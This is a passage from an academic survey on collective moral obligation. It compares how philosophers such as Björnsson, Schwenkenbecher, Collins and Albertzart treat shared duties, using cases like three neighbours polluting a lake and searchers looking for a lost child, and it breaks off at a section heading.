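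Suppose each commuter asks what she should do, given what the others will do. Schwenkenbecher calls this I-reasoning. Like Alice, each commuter makes a difference only if the others are exactly one person short, which is unlikely and almost impossible for her to check. Every commuter can reason this way, and the man may die as a result. A commuter who uses we-reasoning instead starts with the best result that the people present could achieve together, then works out what each of them must do to bring it about.

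She holds that people have a collective obligation precisely when they ought to reason in the second way. Each of them, if conscientious, must have reason to believe that the joint option is morally best, to count it among the available options, and to choose her own actions accordingly. They must also be able to carry out the task together, and it must not be too burdensome or conflict with a more important duty.

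In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson use a different rescue case to show what I-reasoning cannot do. Three children are trapped in a burning building, one in the first room and two in the second. Agnetha and Benny approach from opposite sides and cannot talk to each other. Each has time to go to only one room, and they can rescue the children in a room only if both go there. The number of children they save depends on their choices as follows:

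| | Benny goes to the first room | Benny goes to the second room |
|---|---|---|
| **Agnetha goes to the first room** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agnetha goes to the second room** | 0 | 2 |

They should obviously go to the second room. But if each asks only what "I" ought to do, the answer is to go wherever the other goes. Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game. Agnetha cannot consistently treat Benny's two choices as equally likely if she knows that he reasons as she does. On that assumption, she would expect to save one child on average by going to the second room and only half a child by going to the first, so she would choose the second. She would then know that Benny will choose it too, so the chance is not 50%. The problem disappears if each of them instead asks what *we* ought to do.

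Blomberg and Petersson propose that several agents have a collective obligation to do something if and only if it would realise the morally best available outcome, they are jointly able to do it, and each of them can see the situation from the group's point of view, identify the joint action as an option and reason about what the group ought to do. They need not actually engage in this "we-reasoning", or even have a duty to. Here they disagree with Schwenkenbecher. Suppose Agnetha and Benny both know that they are too weak-willed to do their parts. We-reasoning would then be pointless, so they have no duty to engage in it. On Schwenkenbecher's account they would therefore have no duty to save the two children either, which Blomberg and Petersson find hard to believe. Björnsson makes the same judgment about Known Reluctance.

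They also criticise Björnsson for not requiring any capacity for we-reasoning. They argue that among people who could only ask "What ought I to do?", individual duties would explain everything, leaving nothing for a shared duty to explain. Similarly, someone who could think only about what to do now could not have a duty to bring up a child. The argument is strongest in cases like the burning building. But in the original version of The Lake, Alice can see without any we-reasoning that stopping might save the fish and cannot hurt them, so three caring neighbours could save them by thinking only as individuals.

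Taking the group's point of view can also lead to a different conclusion from taking the individual's, even when nobody is known to be unwilling. Blomberg and Petersson change the example so that Agnetha and Benny can each save one child alone, in separate rooms, or save three together in another room. If only one of them goes to the three, that person will save nobody. As a group, they ought to save the three. But suppose morality lets each person give special weight to the children he or she personally saves. Then Agnetha, thinking as an individual who doesn't know what Benny will do, may go to the child she is certain to save. Blomberg and Petersson conclude that what she may do is relative to a perspective, and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to choose between the two. As they read her, Schwenkenbecher thinks there are reasons for taking one perspective or the other that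 don't depend on which one a person already occupies.

### Are people jointly able to do what some of them refuse to do?

All these accounts require the members to be able to succeed together. On one simple analysis, two people are jointly able to produce an outcome if each can do a certain action, the two actions are compatible and together produce the outcome, and the people could in principle combine them intentionally. The analysis doesn't require them to be willing. If Hannah can play the piano, Jane can play the flute, and each can adapt to the other, they are able to play a duet even if neither wants to.

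Blomberg and Petersson report an opposing argument by Frank Hindriks that members of a group can act jointly only if they can rely on one another's willingness. If Agnetha refuses to help, Benny cannot contribute to a joint rescue, so the two cannot carry one out. Blomberg and Petersson reply that Agnetha's refusal takes away Benny's opportunity to use his ability, but not the ability itself. Similarly, they argue, a person may not start a project today because she expects to be unwilling to continue tomorrow, but she is still able to complete it. The comparison helps their case, though a person usually has more influence over her own future conduct than over a stranger's.

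A real lack of ability, however, can excuse a group. Aas considers beachgoers who could save a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. They have no duty to save the swimmer if too few of them can swim. They may also have none if they share no language and so could not coordinate, however willing they were. If the water is full of sharks, they may be excused because the rescue would ask too much of them, even if they could carry it out.

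Joint ability also comes in degrees, and people who are very unlikely to succeed may have too little of it to have a duty. This is a particular problem for large groups. In 2013 Schwenkenbecher opposed the idea that very large groups could have collective obligations to solve problems such as global poverty. Schwenkenbecher later gave the idea a qualified defence in *Getting Our Act Together*, with the caveat that most people can only contribute to efforts that others have started.

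### Knowledge and success

The accounts differ on how much the members must know about one another, and to a lesser extent on whether they must succeed.

| Account | What must the members know? | Does the duty include success? |
|---|---|---|
| Björnsson | Nothing about one another, if their caring would ensure the outcome anyway | Yes, if caring would ensure it; otherwise they owe at most an attempt |
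| Schwenkenbecher | Each needs reason to think the joint option best, and must be able to work out her own part | Yes, if the evidence supports aiming at it |
| Aas | They may be unsure what the others will do | Yes, if general readiness would make it likely enough |
| Wringe | They need not see that they have to collaborate, or how | Yes |
| Blomberg and Petersson | Each must be able to recognise the joint action as an option | Yes, though they may achieve it by accident |

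Björnsson supports his undemanding view about knowledge with a variation in which each neighbour thinks she is the only polluter and could save the fish by herself. He thinks the neighbours would still be jointly to blame if the fish died. Blomberg and Petersson's conditions seem to imply the opposite, at least if the neighbours cannot discover one another, because then none of them could identify a joint rescue as an option. The example is not decisive, since each neighbour has an ordinary individual reason to stop polluting, given what she believes. If all three ignored that reason, one could criticise each of them for doing so without supposing that they shared a duty.

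Schwenkenbecher requires more knowledge because she thinks people's duties depend on the evidence available to them. If one of the two hikers has no evidence that lifting the tree together is the best option, they may have no collective obligation yet. The other can create one by calling her over and explaining. But people don't always need evidence that others will cooperate. Suppose two strangers in separate rooms learn that a trapped person will go free if both press a button. Schwenkenbecher thinks each should press it, although neither knows what the other will do.

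The accounts differ when the members' best efforts might fail. Suppose the beachgoers' human chain would probably, but not certainly, reach the swimmer. On Björnsson's analysis, they have a duty to try to save the swimmer, since even perfect caring would not ensure a rescue. Aas's condition requires only that they would be likely enough to succeed, so they can have a duty to save the swimmer. If they all do everything they can and the swimmer still drowns, they have fulfilled their duty on Björnsson's view. On Aas's view it is less clear whether they have, and one might say that they turned out not to have been able to save the swimmer.

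When success is possible, a duty to bring it about can require more of each person than a set of duties to contribute. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *Joint Oughts and the Agency Principle*, argues that people with a collective obligation may be responsible for the success of the joint effort. They may have to coordinate it, make sure that the others know what they need to know, and do some of what others fail to do. Suppose Alice disposes of her solvent and goes home, while Bertha is still undecided and Claudia has not heard the news. Alice has fulfilled a duty to contribute. If she shares a duty to save the fish, she may also have to talk to Bertha and inform Claudia.

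## Could all such duties be individual duties to do one's part?

A sceptic can agree that Alice ought to talk to Bertha and inform Claudia and still deny that the three of them share a duty to save the fish. Alice may have several duties of her own, one to dispose of her solvent safely and others to speak to her neighbours, and Bertha and Claudia may have similar ones. According to the sceptic, these individual duties are all that the three of them owe.

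### The agency objection

Philosophers call the main argument for this view the agency objection. It has three premises:

1. The point of a duty is to guide the actions of whoever has it.
2. Only an agent can follow such guidance.
3. An unorganised group is not an agent.

It follows that an unorganised group has no duties. Aas disputes the third premise, arguing that if the members of a group have the same individual duties they would have as parts of an agent with a duty to act, they plausibly already are such an agent, at least in a minimal sense. Other defenders of shared duties, such as Schwenkenbecher, accept the whole argument but think it doesn't affect these duties, because individuals hold them jointly.

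Maike Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, finds this reply incomplete. If the neighbours jointly ought to save the fish, they must jointly be able to, and an ability is a power that an agent can choose to use. None of the three can make that choice for the others. They could make it together, but choosing together is itself a joint action, so they would already need a joint ability. Albertzart accepts that people can do things together, and explains this through abilities that each person has individually. Alice and Bertha each have the ability to save the fish with the other, and each ability depends on the other person being able and willing to act.

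Blomberg and Petersson's distinction between an ability and the opportunity to use it counts against making willingness a condition. The account also fits The Lake rather awkwardly, because it limits joint abilities to joint actions, whereas the fish will survive if two neighbours stop polluting for separate reasons. Albertzart replies that individuals and organised bodies can still have duties concerning an outcome that comes about by accumulation.

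### Duties that nobody can act on

Holly Lawford-Smith thinks it is unhelpful, as well as mistaken, to ascribe duties to groups such as humanity or the affluent. She calls such duties "impotent" because these groups cannot act. People who are told that humanity must stop climate change still don't know what they should do as individuals.

Lawford-Smith accepts that claims about a group are sometimes shorthand for claims about every member. Suppose a supermarket will stop using plastic bags only if no customer complains. "The customers should not complain" then means that each customer should not complain. The shorthand also works when every contribution does some good on its own, as with donations for mosquito nets. The Lake fits neither pattern, since two neighbours are enough and one alone achieves nothing.

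In many other cases, she argues, what a person should do depends on the others, as it does in Known Reluctance. Suppose a broken-down car will move only if three friends push, and two of them refuse. It would be silly for the third to push alone. But this complicates her supermarket example, which also requires everyone's contribution. If one customer has already complained, the silence of the rest achieves nothing either.

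Wringe would say that a shared duty can guide people by giving them reason to coordinate. Lawford-Smith accepts that individuals would have to do much the same things on either view. But he starts from the group's duty, while she starts from the good that an organised group could do.

A harder case for her comes from Virginia Held. Seven strangers are in a subway car when one attacks another and strangles him over several minutes. None of the five bystanders could stop the attacker alone, but two or more very probably could without serious injury. All five do nothing, and Held holds them responsible together for failing to act.

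Lawford-Smith concedes that strangers like these can act together reliably if they are responsive, meaning that each notices what needs doing and adjusts to what the others do. She prefers to attribute this responsiveness to the individuals, though one could say that their common norms already make them a kind of agent. On her view, each should have been ready to respond and to prompt the others, and this explains everything that ought to have happened without giving the five a duty as a group.

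She also thinks that if the bystanders do nothing, she can criticise each of them and lament the death but cannot call it avoidable, because no agent had control over it. This uncomfortable concession seems unnecessary. The death was avoidable in the ordinary sense that it would probably not have happened if two passengers had intervened. A sceptic about shared duties could call it avoidable by allowing that the passengers were able to prevent it.

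### Ability without obligation

In *Abilities and Obligations*, Stephanie Collins argues that unorganised groups can have abilities, but that at least the large ones, such as humanity or the world's carbon emitters, cannot have obligations.

On her analysis, a group can produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. The three neighbours at the lake can save the fish because each can stop polluting, and the fish will survive if all three do. People can have such an ability without knowing it. For example, shoppers and sellers who have never thought about the market as a whole can together standardise the price of milk.

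Collins gives several reasons for ascribing the ability to the group instead of listing what each member can do. The outcome depends on how the members' actions fit together. The group's ability can also persist when its membership changes or when different members can do different things, and citing it often explains what happened more simply. The robustness requirement excludes flukes. For example, fifty philosophers at a conference can all throw darts, but the group does not have the ability to make every member hit the bull's eye on the same evening.

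Albertzart doubts that robustness is enough, because a large crowd of hopeless players will almost certainly hit the bull's eye at least once. If 500 players each have a 1% chance with a single throw, the chance of at least one hit is over 99%. Collins's analysis seems to imply that the crowd has an ability to hit the bull's eye, although nobody in it can do so at will. Albertzart regards this as a mere potentiality, like the power of many walkers to wear a path across a lawn without meaning to. But the example hardly weakens Collins's claim about obligations, since she agrees that a group can have abilities of this undemanding kind without a duty to use them.

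Collins argues that having a duty also requires the capacity to make decisions. When we demand something of someone, or advise them to do it, we leave the decision to them, so there would be no point in making demands on something that could not decide how to respond.

Collins then considers whether an unorganised group could make a decision. Every member might decide on the same thing, but each would control only their own decision, and the group has no rule that combines these into one. Members of an internet forum might persuade one another to agree, but each would still have the final say over their own actions. Two people might make conditional commitments, such as "I'll go for a walk if you will". Collins compares them to two drivers in traffic, each of whom has decided to turn left if the other does. She thinks it would be strange to say that the pair had made a decision if both turned.

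Defenders of joint duties can reply that the members' own decisions are enough. Collins answers that some tasks are too large for this. If God or aliens told everyone through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change, no listener could use this instruction directly in deciding what to do, because it goes so far beyond any individual's powers. Collins allows that joint obligations may be more plausible between two people.

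Her concession weakens the general argument. If the neighbours at Forest Lake were told over a loudspeaker to save the fish, Alice also couldn't do that alone, but she would know what to do with her solvent. So a duty can guide people even if none of them can fulfil it individually. The trouble with "halt climate change" must be that it is so hard to work out one's own part from it. Schwenkenbecher's account already allows for this difficulty, and Collins quotes her as saying that ordinary citizens' obligations to tackle problems such as poverty are often collective only in a very weak sense. She and Collins may therefore disagree less about particular cases than their general positions suggest.

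### Steps towards a group that can act

If humanity has no duty to halt climate change, individuals may still have a duty to help create something that could. In earlier work, Collins called these "duties to collectivise". They require people to take steps towards forming a group that can decide and act.

The human chain on the beach was originally her example. As Aas describes her position, each beachgoer must first help set up a way to coordinate. Once they have one, they are a group agent with a duty to save the swimmer. Until then, only the individuals have duties. Lawford-Smith takes up the idea and adds that, to coordinate, people should signal that they are willing to cooperate, persuade those who are not, and be ready to go first or to follow whoever does.

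These are duties to contribute, and the swimmer may drown even if everyone fulfils them. Lawford-Smith admits that people who are all willing to cooperate can still fail to agree on an aim or on who should do what. In the subway car, five willing passengers might each hope that someone else will get closest to the attacker.

There is also a threat of regress, as Lawford-Smith (2012) pointed out in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*. If people owe their share of a joint task only when they believe the others will do theirs, then Alice would have to help form the group, which nobody can do alone, only if she believed the others would help too. The same problem would arise for any earlier step that needed their cooperation.

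Her later answer is that the individual steps do not need anyone else's cooperation. Alice can tell Bertha that she is willing to stop, whatever Bertha says in return. Such steps also usually take little effort, since a nod or a name on an online list may be enough. This shows that Alice can fulfil the duty, but not that doing so always has a point. If she knows that both neighbours will ignore her, telling them will achieve no more than stopping on her own would. The best answer may be that people seldom know they will be ignored before they ask.

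Aas thinks the duty to save the swimmer falls on the beachgoers before they have organised, and that the duty includes organising. Lawford-Smith had argued that the German army was unable to assassinate Hitler because, amid general mistrust, too few officers could signal that they were willing. Aas replies that this depends on what the officers could have done about the mistrust. If old ideas of military honour kept them from telling the lies needed to get round the secret police, and they could have given up those ideas, then the army could have acted, unless the danger or the dishonesty was too much to ask of its officers. Collins could agree that the officers should have tried to organise. But, at least if they were too disorganised to count as an agent, Collins would say that each officer failed to take steps towards a plot, whereas on Aas's view they would also have failed together in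 a duty to kill Hitler.

A duty to collectivise makes most sense when people have different roles and someone has to assign them. In The Lake, everyone's part is the same and obvious. The neighbours could found an association, but they could also just stop using the solvent, so a duty to organise first would add an unnecessary step. Lawford-Smith's appeal to responsiveness fits this case better.

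### "I will if you will"

Albertzart proposes an intermediate view in *Being Jointly Obligated* (2023). Albertzart rejects group duties, irreducible joint duties and duties to collectivise, but holds that people can still be jointly obligated to prevent a harm. On this view, being jointly obligated is a state made up of two kinds of individual duty, with no joint obligation over and above them. Each person has a conditional duty to act if the others will, and an unconditional duty to show that they are ready to act.

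In The Lake, the view would work roughly as follows:

1. Alice has a duty to stop polluting if at least one of her neighbours will, and Bertha and Claudia have matching duties. Alice can fulfil hers without controlling anyone else, so it is compatible with "ought" implies "can".
2. Each also has a duty to show that she is ready, whatever the others do. Alice might tell her neighbours that she will stop if one of them will.
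3. Her statement satisfies the condition in Bertha's duty and in Claudia's, and both now have an unconditional duty to stop.
4. When Bertha says the same, Alice's duty becomes unconditional too.

If all three do what they now ought to do, the fish survive. Each neighbour can change what the others owe, so their duties are more closely linked than ordinary parallel duties are.

The condition has to be that *at least* one other neighbour will stop. If it were that exactly one other will stop, nobody's condition would hold once all three had said they were ready to stop, and they could all carry on. But the "at least one" condition requires Claudia to stop even when Alice and Bertha are certain to do so and the fish are already safe. She might still have a duty to stop in that case, out of fairness or as insurance in case one of them changes her mind.

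The conditional duties would not be enough by themselves. Suppose each neighbour had to stop only if at least one of the others actually stopped.

| How many stop? | What happens to the fish? | Who has broken her conditional duty? |
|---|---|---|
| None | They die | Nobody |
| One | They die | The other two |
| Two | They survive | The third |
| All three | They survive | Nobody |

The neighbours all comply if they all stop, but also if they all carry on. If each waits for someone else to begin, the fish die and nobody has done anything wrong. This can happen even when everyone is sincere. If Alice says "I'll stop once you have" and Bertha says the same, they may both wait forever.

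Robert Goodin has suggested a solution, which Aas reports in a footnote. Alice must be willing to stop if Bertha does, and also if Bertha *would* stop on condition that Alice did. When both are willing in both ways, each one's conditional willingness is enough for the other to stop, and neither has to see the other act first. *Being Jointly Obligated* reaches a similar result by letting a statement of readiness satisfy the condition. The duty to make that statement is unconditional, so nobody may wait for someone else to speak first.

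Alice could also break the deadlock by stopping. As the table shows, her neighbours would then each have to follow. This is reasonable in The Lake, where she loses little by going first. It would be a bad idea in Known Reluctance and Hastened Demise, where one person's restraint kills the fish sooner, and worse in an operating theatre with nobody to stitch up the patient. In such cases it is much safer to begin by saying that one is ready to do one's part.

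Like Aas's duty to be prepared, the readiness duty explains what is wrong when nobody cares. Goodin, in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, argues that other people's unwillingness can excuse someone who was genuinely willing to play her part if they were willing to play theirs. It cannot excuse everyone when all of them are unwilling. If none of the neighbours shows that she is ready, all three have failed in this duty.

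Björnsson would count the neighbours' failure to save the fish as a further failure. On Albertzart's view, they have broken only the duty to show readiness. That may seem too minor a fault when so much was at stake, but a small omission can be a serious wrong if a great deal depends on it, as when someone fails to shout a warning. So the sceptic can explain why each neighbour's silence matters. The sceptic will find it harder to say that they did wrong by letting the fish die, since none of them could have saved the fish alone.

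Some philosophers also deny that a person's reasons for doing her part depend on whether the others are willing to do theirs. Woodard (2003) argues in *Group-Based Reasons for Action* that there is sometimes a reason to play one's part in a good group action even if too few others will cooperate. This could give Alice a reason to stop when her neighbours refuse, though other considerations might well outweigh it, and surely do if stopping would hasten the death of the fish.

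### When the members are organisations

Companies and government agencies can make decisions, so the agency objection does not apply to them individually. Lawford-Smith imagines a furniture removal company whose four members drop a piano in a stairwell and trap a child. The company has a duty to lift the piano. If one member, Kewa, believes that the other three will help, he must take a share of the weight that suits his strength, and he may have to persuade them to do their shares. Suppose instead that the four run away and four strangers come up the stairs. The strangers do not belong to a company whose duty could give rise to theirs, so any duty they have to get together and lift the piano must rest on the fact that it would be good if they did.

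The dispute about shared duties also arises for groups of companies, which can be in the same position as the strangers. Suppose that three boatyards, rather than three neighbours, are polluting Forest Lake. Each yard can have a duty to change its solvent, and its managers can tell the staff to do so. But the three yards have no common board or way of voting, so together they are no more an agent than Alice, Bertha and Claudia were.

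Aas discusses Germany's invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1939. Several major powers denounced it, but the League of Nations could not coordinate an intervention. Each power had a government that could decide and act, but the group of powers had none. Aas thinks they probably still had an obligation to intervene. If Collins and Lawford-Smith are right, each government instead had a duty to work towards an alliance or an effective League, which could then have had a duty to intervene. On the view in *Being Jointly Obligated*, each government should have gone beyond denouncing the invasion and made it known that it would intervene if enough others would.

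Organisations have some advantages over crowds of individuals. They can usually find out who the others are, and they can negotiate and sign agreements. Albertzart notes that group agents may be able to act jointly even when their individual members cannot, and mentions the European Union and the coalition in the 1990–91 Gulf War. Collins's worry about scale is also weaker here, because one of three boatyards can work out its part in saving a lake much more easily than one of several billion people can work out theirs in halting climate change. However, a company cannot show that it is ready just by nodding. Someone with authority has to approve the commitment, and the next management may withdraw it.

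If the boatyards founded an association with binding votes, even a sceptic could accept that the association had a duty to save the fish. Since two yards are enough, an association of two could ensure that the fish survived even if the third refused to join. If the task needed all three, the association and the third yard would again be two agents with no common way of deciding.

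## Can agents share a duty to contribute without a duty to bring the outcome about?

Any two of the boatyards can save the fish in Forest Lake, but people often face tasks they might fail at even if they all do their best. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks describes a child lost in a shopping mall. Her parents and many others search for an hour without finding her. By then someone has most likely taken her away, and the searchers have little chance of finding her elsewhere, but Hindriks thinks it would be outrageous for them to stop looking.

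The searchers clearly owe the child something, but it would be odd to say they owe her a safe return, since no amount of care could guarantee it. They seem to have a duty to contribute to her safe return without a duty to bring it about.

### Four combinations

Hindriks thinks people could stop searching after an hour if the child had lost only her teddy bear, even if the chance of finding it were the same. The two searches and two versions of The Lake cover every combination of the two duties.

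| Case | Duty to bring about the outcome? | Duty to contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| The Lake | Yes: the fish would survive if all three neighbours cared | Yes: each should stop polluting |
| Known Reluctance and Hastened Demise | Yes, for the same reason | No: one neighbour's restraint would only kill the fish sooner |
| The lost child | No: the searchers might care as much as they should and still not find her | Yes: each should keep looking |
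| The lost teddy bear, after an hour | No | No: the chance of success is too low to justify the trouble |

A sceptic about shared duties would deny that the neighbours have a duty to bring about the outcome in either version of The Lake, so the sceptic would see nothing distinctive in the case of the lost child. But those who think that the neighbours do share a duty to save the fish have to explain why the searchers don't share a duty to find the child.

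### Why people may owe less than the outcome

Björnsson can explain the difference with the test he applies to the neighbours. If the searchers all cared, they would look hard for the child but might not find her, so they have at most a duty to try.

But no one can rule out every risk, so if a duty to bring something about required certainty, people would have hardly any such duties. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) suggest instead that someone can be responsible for an outcome if they know a feasible way to produce it, and can monitor and correct the process well enough to ensure the outcome in normal circumstances. For example, the director of a public transport company must hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and arrange regular inspections. These steps would keep passengers safe in normal circumstances, though perhaps not in a storm or a terrorist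 attack.

On this view, a director who has taken all these steps has fully met the responsibility even if a storm then kills a passenger. The responsibility is therefore less than a strict duty to bring about the passengers' safety, but much more than a duty to do something helpful. A director who bought good brakes and then lost interest would have contributed to safety but still fallen short. The searchers in the mall do not meet even this relaxed standard, because failing to find a child whom someone has taken away is not abnormal.

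It matters whether success depends on luck or on other people. Suppose that the fish will survive only if the three neighbours stop polluting and a factory owner upstream, whom they cannot influence, stops too. The three cannot ensure that the fish survive, so taken by themselves they owe at most their own restraint. But the fish would survive if all four people cared, so on Björnsson's test the four share a duty to save them. The neighbours' duty to contribute then accompanies a wider group's duty to bring about the outcome. If the fish's survival depends on a disease instead of the factory owner, no wider group could ensure it, so the neighbours have a duty to contribute but no group has a duty to bring about the outcome.

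Judgements about blame also suggest that the searchers have no duty to succeed. Roth (2020), in *Collective Responsibility and Entitlement to Collective Reasons for Action*, holds that nobody should blame an agent for a bad outcome if the agent did all that could reasonably be expected and was unlucky. If so, searchers who cannot be blamed for failing to find the child had no obligation to find her, at least in Björnsson's blame-related sense of "obligation".

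Some aims have no end point, which is another reason to doubt that people owe an outcome. People who ought to help relieve poverty never finish relieving it, so it is unclear what would fulfil a duty to bring relief about. The philosopher S. A. Schroeder suggests that some imperfect duties, which leave people some freedom about when to act and how much to do, may really be obligations of groups. If helping the poor is one, people can share a duty to do it without owing any particular result.

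It is also hard to say who would belong to the group. Schwenkenbecher (2020) argues that ordinary citizens can still change the world, but only collectively, and counts every capable moral agent among them. A government can make such an aim more definite by setting a target, such as halving child poverty in ten years, and one can then ask who has a duty to reach it. But people can have a duty to help before any target is set.

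Sometimes one agent has a duty to contribute to an outcome while another has the duty to bring it about. Van de Poel and Sand describe a resident who worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. She cannot install traffic lights or lower the speed limit, and they think it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for making the roads safe, which is a job for civil servants or the city council. She may still have a duty to report a broken light, even though she has no duty to fix it. She could also take on responsibility for making the roads safe, for example by running for the council. Van de Poel and Sand think this is usually admirable rather than required, though it can become a duty if the danger is serious or she is unusually well placed to deal with it.

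The duty to bring the outcome about may fall on a group to which the contributors belong. Edmundson (2015) holds that a state can have its own obligations, and that some kinds pass to its members as obligations to do a fair share. If a member's share would partly fulfil the group's obligation, the member owes that share whatever the others do. A taxpayer could therefore do everything she owes towards a public programme that her state never completes.

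Helping people is different from substituting for them. Björnsson and Brülde call a responsibility secondary if it depends on others failing to meet theirs. If neither of a child's parents can look after her, for instance, the job may fall to the extended family or a government agency. A grandmother who has to take over must then see that the child is all right, so she already had a conditional duty concerning the outcome.

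Securing an outcome can also be too demanding. Björnsson and Brülde think that someone who could save a drowning child only by risking their own life may not be responsible for saving the child, even if nobody else is likelier to succeed. That person would surely still have to shout for help or throw a rope. But when securing an outcome is too demanding, people have a duty to contribute without a duty to bring the outcome about only if the less demanding steps might not be enough. If the rope were sure to reach the child, whoever was holding it would have a duty to save her.

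### Contributing when it makes no difference

In all these cases, contributing has some chance of doing good. Torpman (2024) argues in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases* that people can have a reason to contribute even when their act makes no difference to the outcome.

Torpman starts from the idea that prospective responsibility gives people a reason not to do wrong. People can do wrong by contributing to a harm when they could avoid contributing, or by contributing to the absence of a desirable benefit. Torpman defines contributing by the strong version of the NESS test and includes deliberate omissions as well as acts. Contributing in this sense does not require making a difference, so people can have a reason to act differently even if the outcome would not change.

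In one of Torpman's examples, a construction worker will fall from a wobbly scaffold unless all five bystanders step in to steady it. You are one of them, and you know that the other four will do nothing. If you stay back, your omission is enough by itself for the worker to fall, so you have contributed to the fall. If you step in, the worker still falls, but you have not contributed to it. Torpman concludes that you have a reason to step in, but only a pro tanto one, which the time and the risk to yourself would normally outweigh.

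Nobody can contribute to a rescue that never happens, but the argument avoids this difficulty because a bystander can still avoid contributing to the fall. Alice can likewise avoid contributing to the death of the fish in Known Reluctance. Solvent from any two of the three neighbours is enough to kill the fish, so if all three carry on, Alice's solvent belongs to two minimal sufficient sets. If she stops, the fish still die, but her solvent is no longer part of what kills them.

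Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong object that dangerous climate change is an emergent property of very large amounts of greenhouse gas. They think no single drive causes even a small part of the danger, just as no single molecule in a quart of slimy oil is even slightly slimy. Torpman replies that votes can contribute to an election victory even though no single vote has the property of winning.

Vague outcomes are harder for Torpman's view to handle. If there is no exact amount at which greenhouse gases become harmful, it may be indeterminate whether a particular emission is part of the cause. Torpman argues that people who emit at least risk contributing to the harm, and have a reason not to take that risk. But, as with the city's water shortage, there may be no minimal sufficient set that an emission could risk belonging to. Torpman accepts that some cases may provide no reason of this sort.

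The reason may also be very weak. In the case of Björnsson's weak swimmer, Torpman can say that a small kindness to someone else outweighs the reason to join a rescue when joining would not improve its chances, but then that reason cannot count for much by itself. Torpman expects it to combine with other reasons, such as fairness and the chance of making a difference, and thinks they might together amount to a requirement.

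### Does a duty to contribute depend on a duty to succeed?

Torpman begins with each person's own conduct, while others begin with what the group owes. For Wringe, what two people owe together explains what each of them must do. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents*, also derives individual duties to promote a joint endeavour from a collective obligation. If all duties to contribute arose in this way, people with no duty to bring about an outcome would have no duty to contribute to it either, and the searchers would have no duty to search.

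Part of this seems right, since searching for the child would make no sense if nobody had any reason to find her. Gardner (2002), in *Reasons for Teamwork*, holds that a reason to do something often gives rise to a reason to try to do it, but only if trying would help one succeed. In an example he takes from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, a hot-air balloon with a child in its basket lands in a windy field, and the people there can keep it down if enough of them hold on to its ropes. If too many let go, those who remain no longer have this reason to hold on, because holding on would do no good. They still have a reason to keep the balloon down, because the child is still in danger.

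Gardner's example is about reasons, and a reason to succeed is much weaker than a duty to succeed. Everyone in the field has a reason to succeed, even when none of them can keep the balloon down. So the importance of the child's life may be enough to give people a reason to try, whether or not anyone has a duty to save her.

Taken strictly, though, Gardner's condition does not suit projects that might fail. He says someone may have a reason to pack skis because snow is about to fall, yet be unsure whether they have that reason. By the same logic, the searchers would have this reason to search only if searching was in fact going to help them find the child. It would be better to let the reason depend on how likely searching is to help.

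Hindriks's account does this. It implies that someone has a pro tanto duty to contribute to an outcome if and only if:

1. their act raises the probability of the outcome by enough;
2. the probability is then high enough; and
3. they have adequate reason to believe all this.

What counts as "enough" depends on how much the outcome matters and how burdensome the act is, so the same small chance is enough when a child is missing but not when a teddy bear is. None of the conditions refers to a group's duty.

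The account implies that a duty only to contribute exists within a middle range, where success is too uncertain for people to owe it but not so unlikely that helping is pointless. Hindriks and Torpman disagree about the lower end of this range. In one of Hindriks's cases, a dehydrated hiker will survive only if three others all give her their remaining water, and one of them, Aiko, flatly refuses. Hindriks thinks the other two have no reason at all to give theirs, though they would have to try to persuade Aiko if they had a decent chance of success. Torpman's argument implies that each of them still has a reason to give, since anyone who keeps their water contributes to the death. The disagreement will seldom affect what they should do, because a hiker can nearly always find a better use for water.

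A duty to contribute can also have grounds that have little to do with the chance of success. Someone who pledges £100 to an appeal owes £100 whether or not the appeal reaches its target. Björnsson and Brülde list several sources of responsibility, not all of which lead to the same kind of duty. On their formulation, the party with the greatest capacity to produce an important outcome is responsible for producing it, but a party that has benefited from a harm is responsible for *contributing* to repair or prevention, to a degree that depends on the benefit. A boatyard that saved a little money by using the cheap solvent might therefore owe part of the cost of cleaning up the lake without having a duty to ensure that the lake gets clean.

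### Can people really share such a duty?

Nothing so far shows that the searchers share a duty, since each might have one of her own. One argument also seems to show that they could not share a duty merely to contribute. If each searcher can fulfil the duty even when the others fail, their duties are parallel, like those of Joe and Jill, who separately promised that someone would meet Eve. If none of them can fulfil it unless they together do a certain amount, such as searching every street within a mile of the mall, they share a duty to bring about a smaller outcome, a complete search, rather than merely to contribute.

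The argument is right that people who share such a duty must achieve something together. Here, they must complete the search. If the searchers cover every street, they have done what they owed even if the child is still missing. They have a duty to bring about the search, which is a duty to contribute to the child's return. The same is true of individuals. Someone who owes £100 to an appeal has to bring it about that the appeal gets £100, and this is still a duty to contribute.

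Whether the searchers share the duty can make a practical difference. If each is responsible for one street, a searcher called Ann has done her duty once she has searched hers. If they share a duty to cover the whole area, they have not fulfilled it while the next street remains unsearched, though Ann may not be the one who should search it.

A shared duty need not require agents to achieve a fixed amount together. According to Gardner, people holding a balloon's ropes may have a common purpose without being a team, since each may merely adjust to what the others do. Members of a team also intend to contribute to the team's effort, which he regards as distinct from the sum of their individual efforts. The searchers might share a duty to search as a team, which they would not fulfil by each searching alone, however many streets they covered.

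Gardner thinks teamwork can prevent failures caused by mutual doubt. Suppose it takes both Ann and Bob to hold the balloon down. If Ann doubts that Bob will hold on, she prepares to let go. This gives Bob a reason to doubt her, and their doubts grow until one of them releases the rope. If they are a team, each has an extra reason to hold on, because releasing the rope would let the other down. This makes them more likely to keep trying when they can succeed, but it gives them no reason to attempt the impossible. However, Gardner treats a team as an agent in its own right, so philosophers who want unorganised people to share duties without forming a new agent cannot accept his account as it stands.

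People can also hold separate duties that are more closely linked than Joe's and Jill's, such as the duty to be prepared that Aas defends. Ann can fulfil hers even if Bob does not fulfil his, but what she has to do depends on what he is likely to do. A reason can also belong to several people together, and Roth argues that one of them can act on it even if what she does makes little difference. On that view, Ann could search her street because *they* have reason to find the child, even if her only duty is to search that street.

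### Three donors and a vaccine

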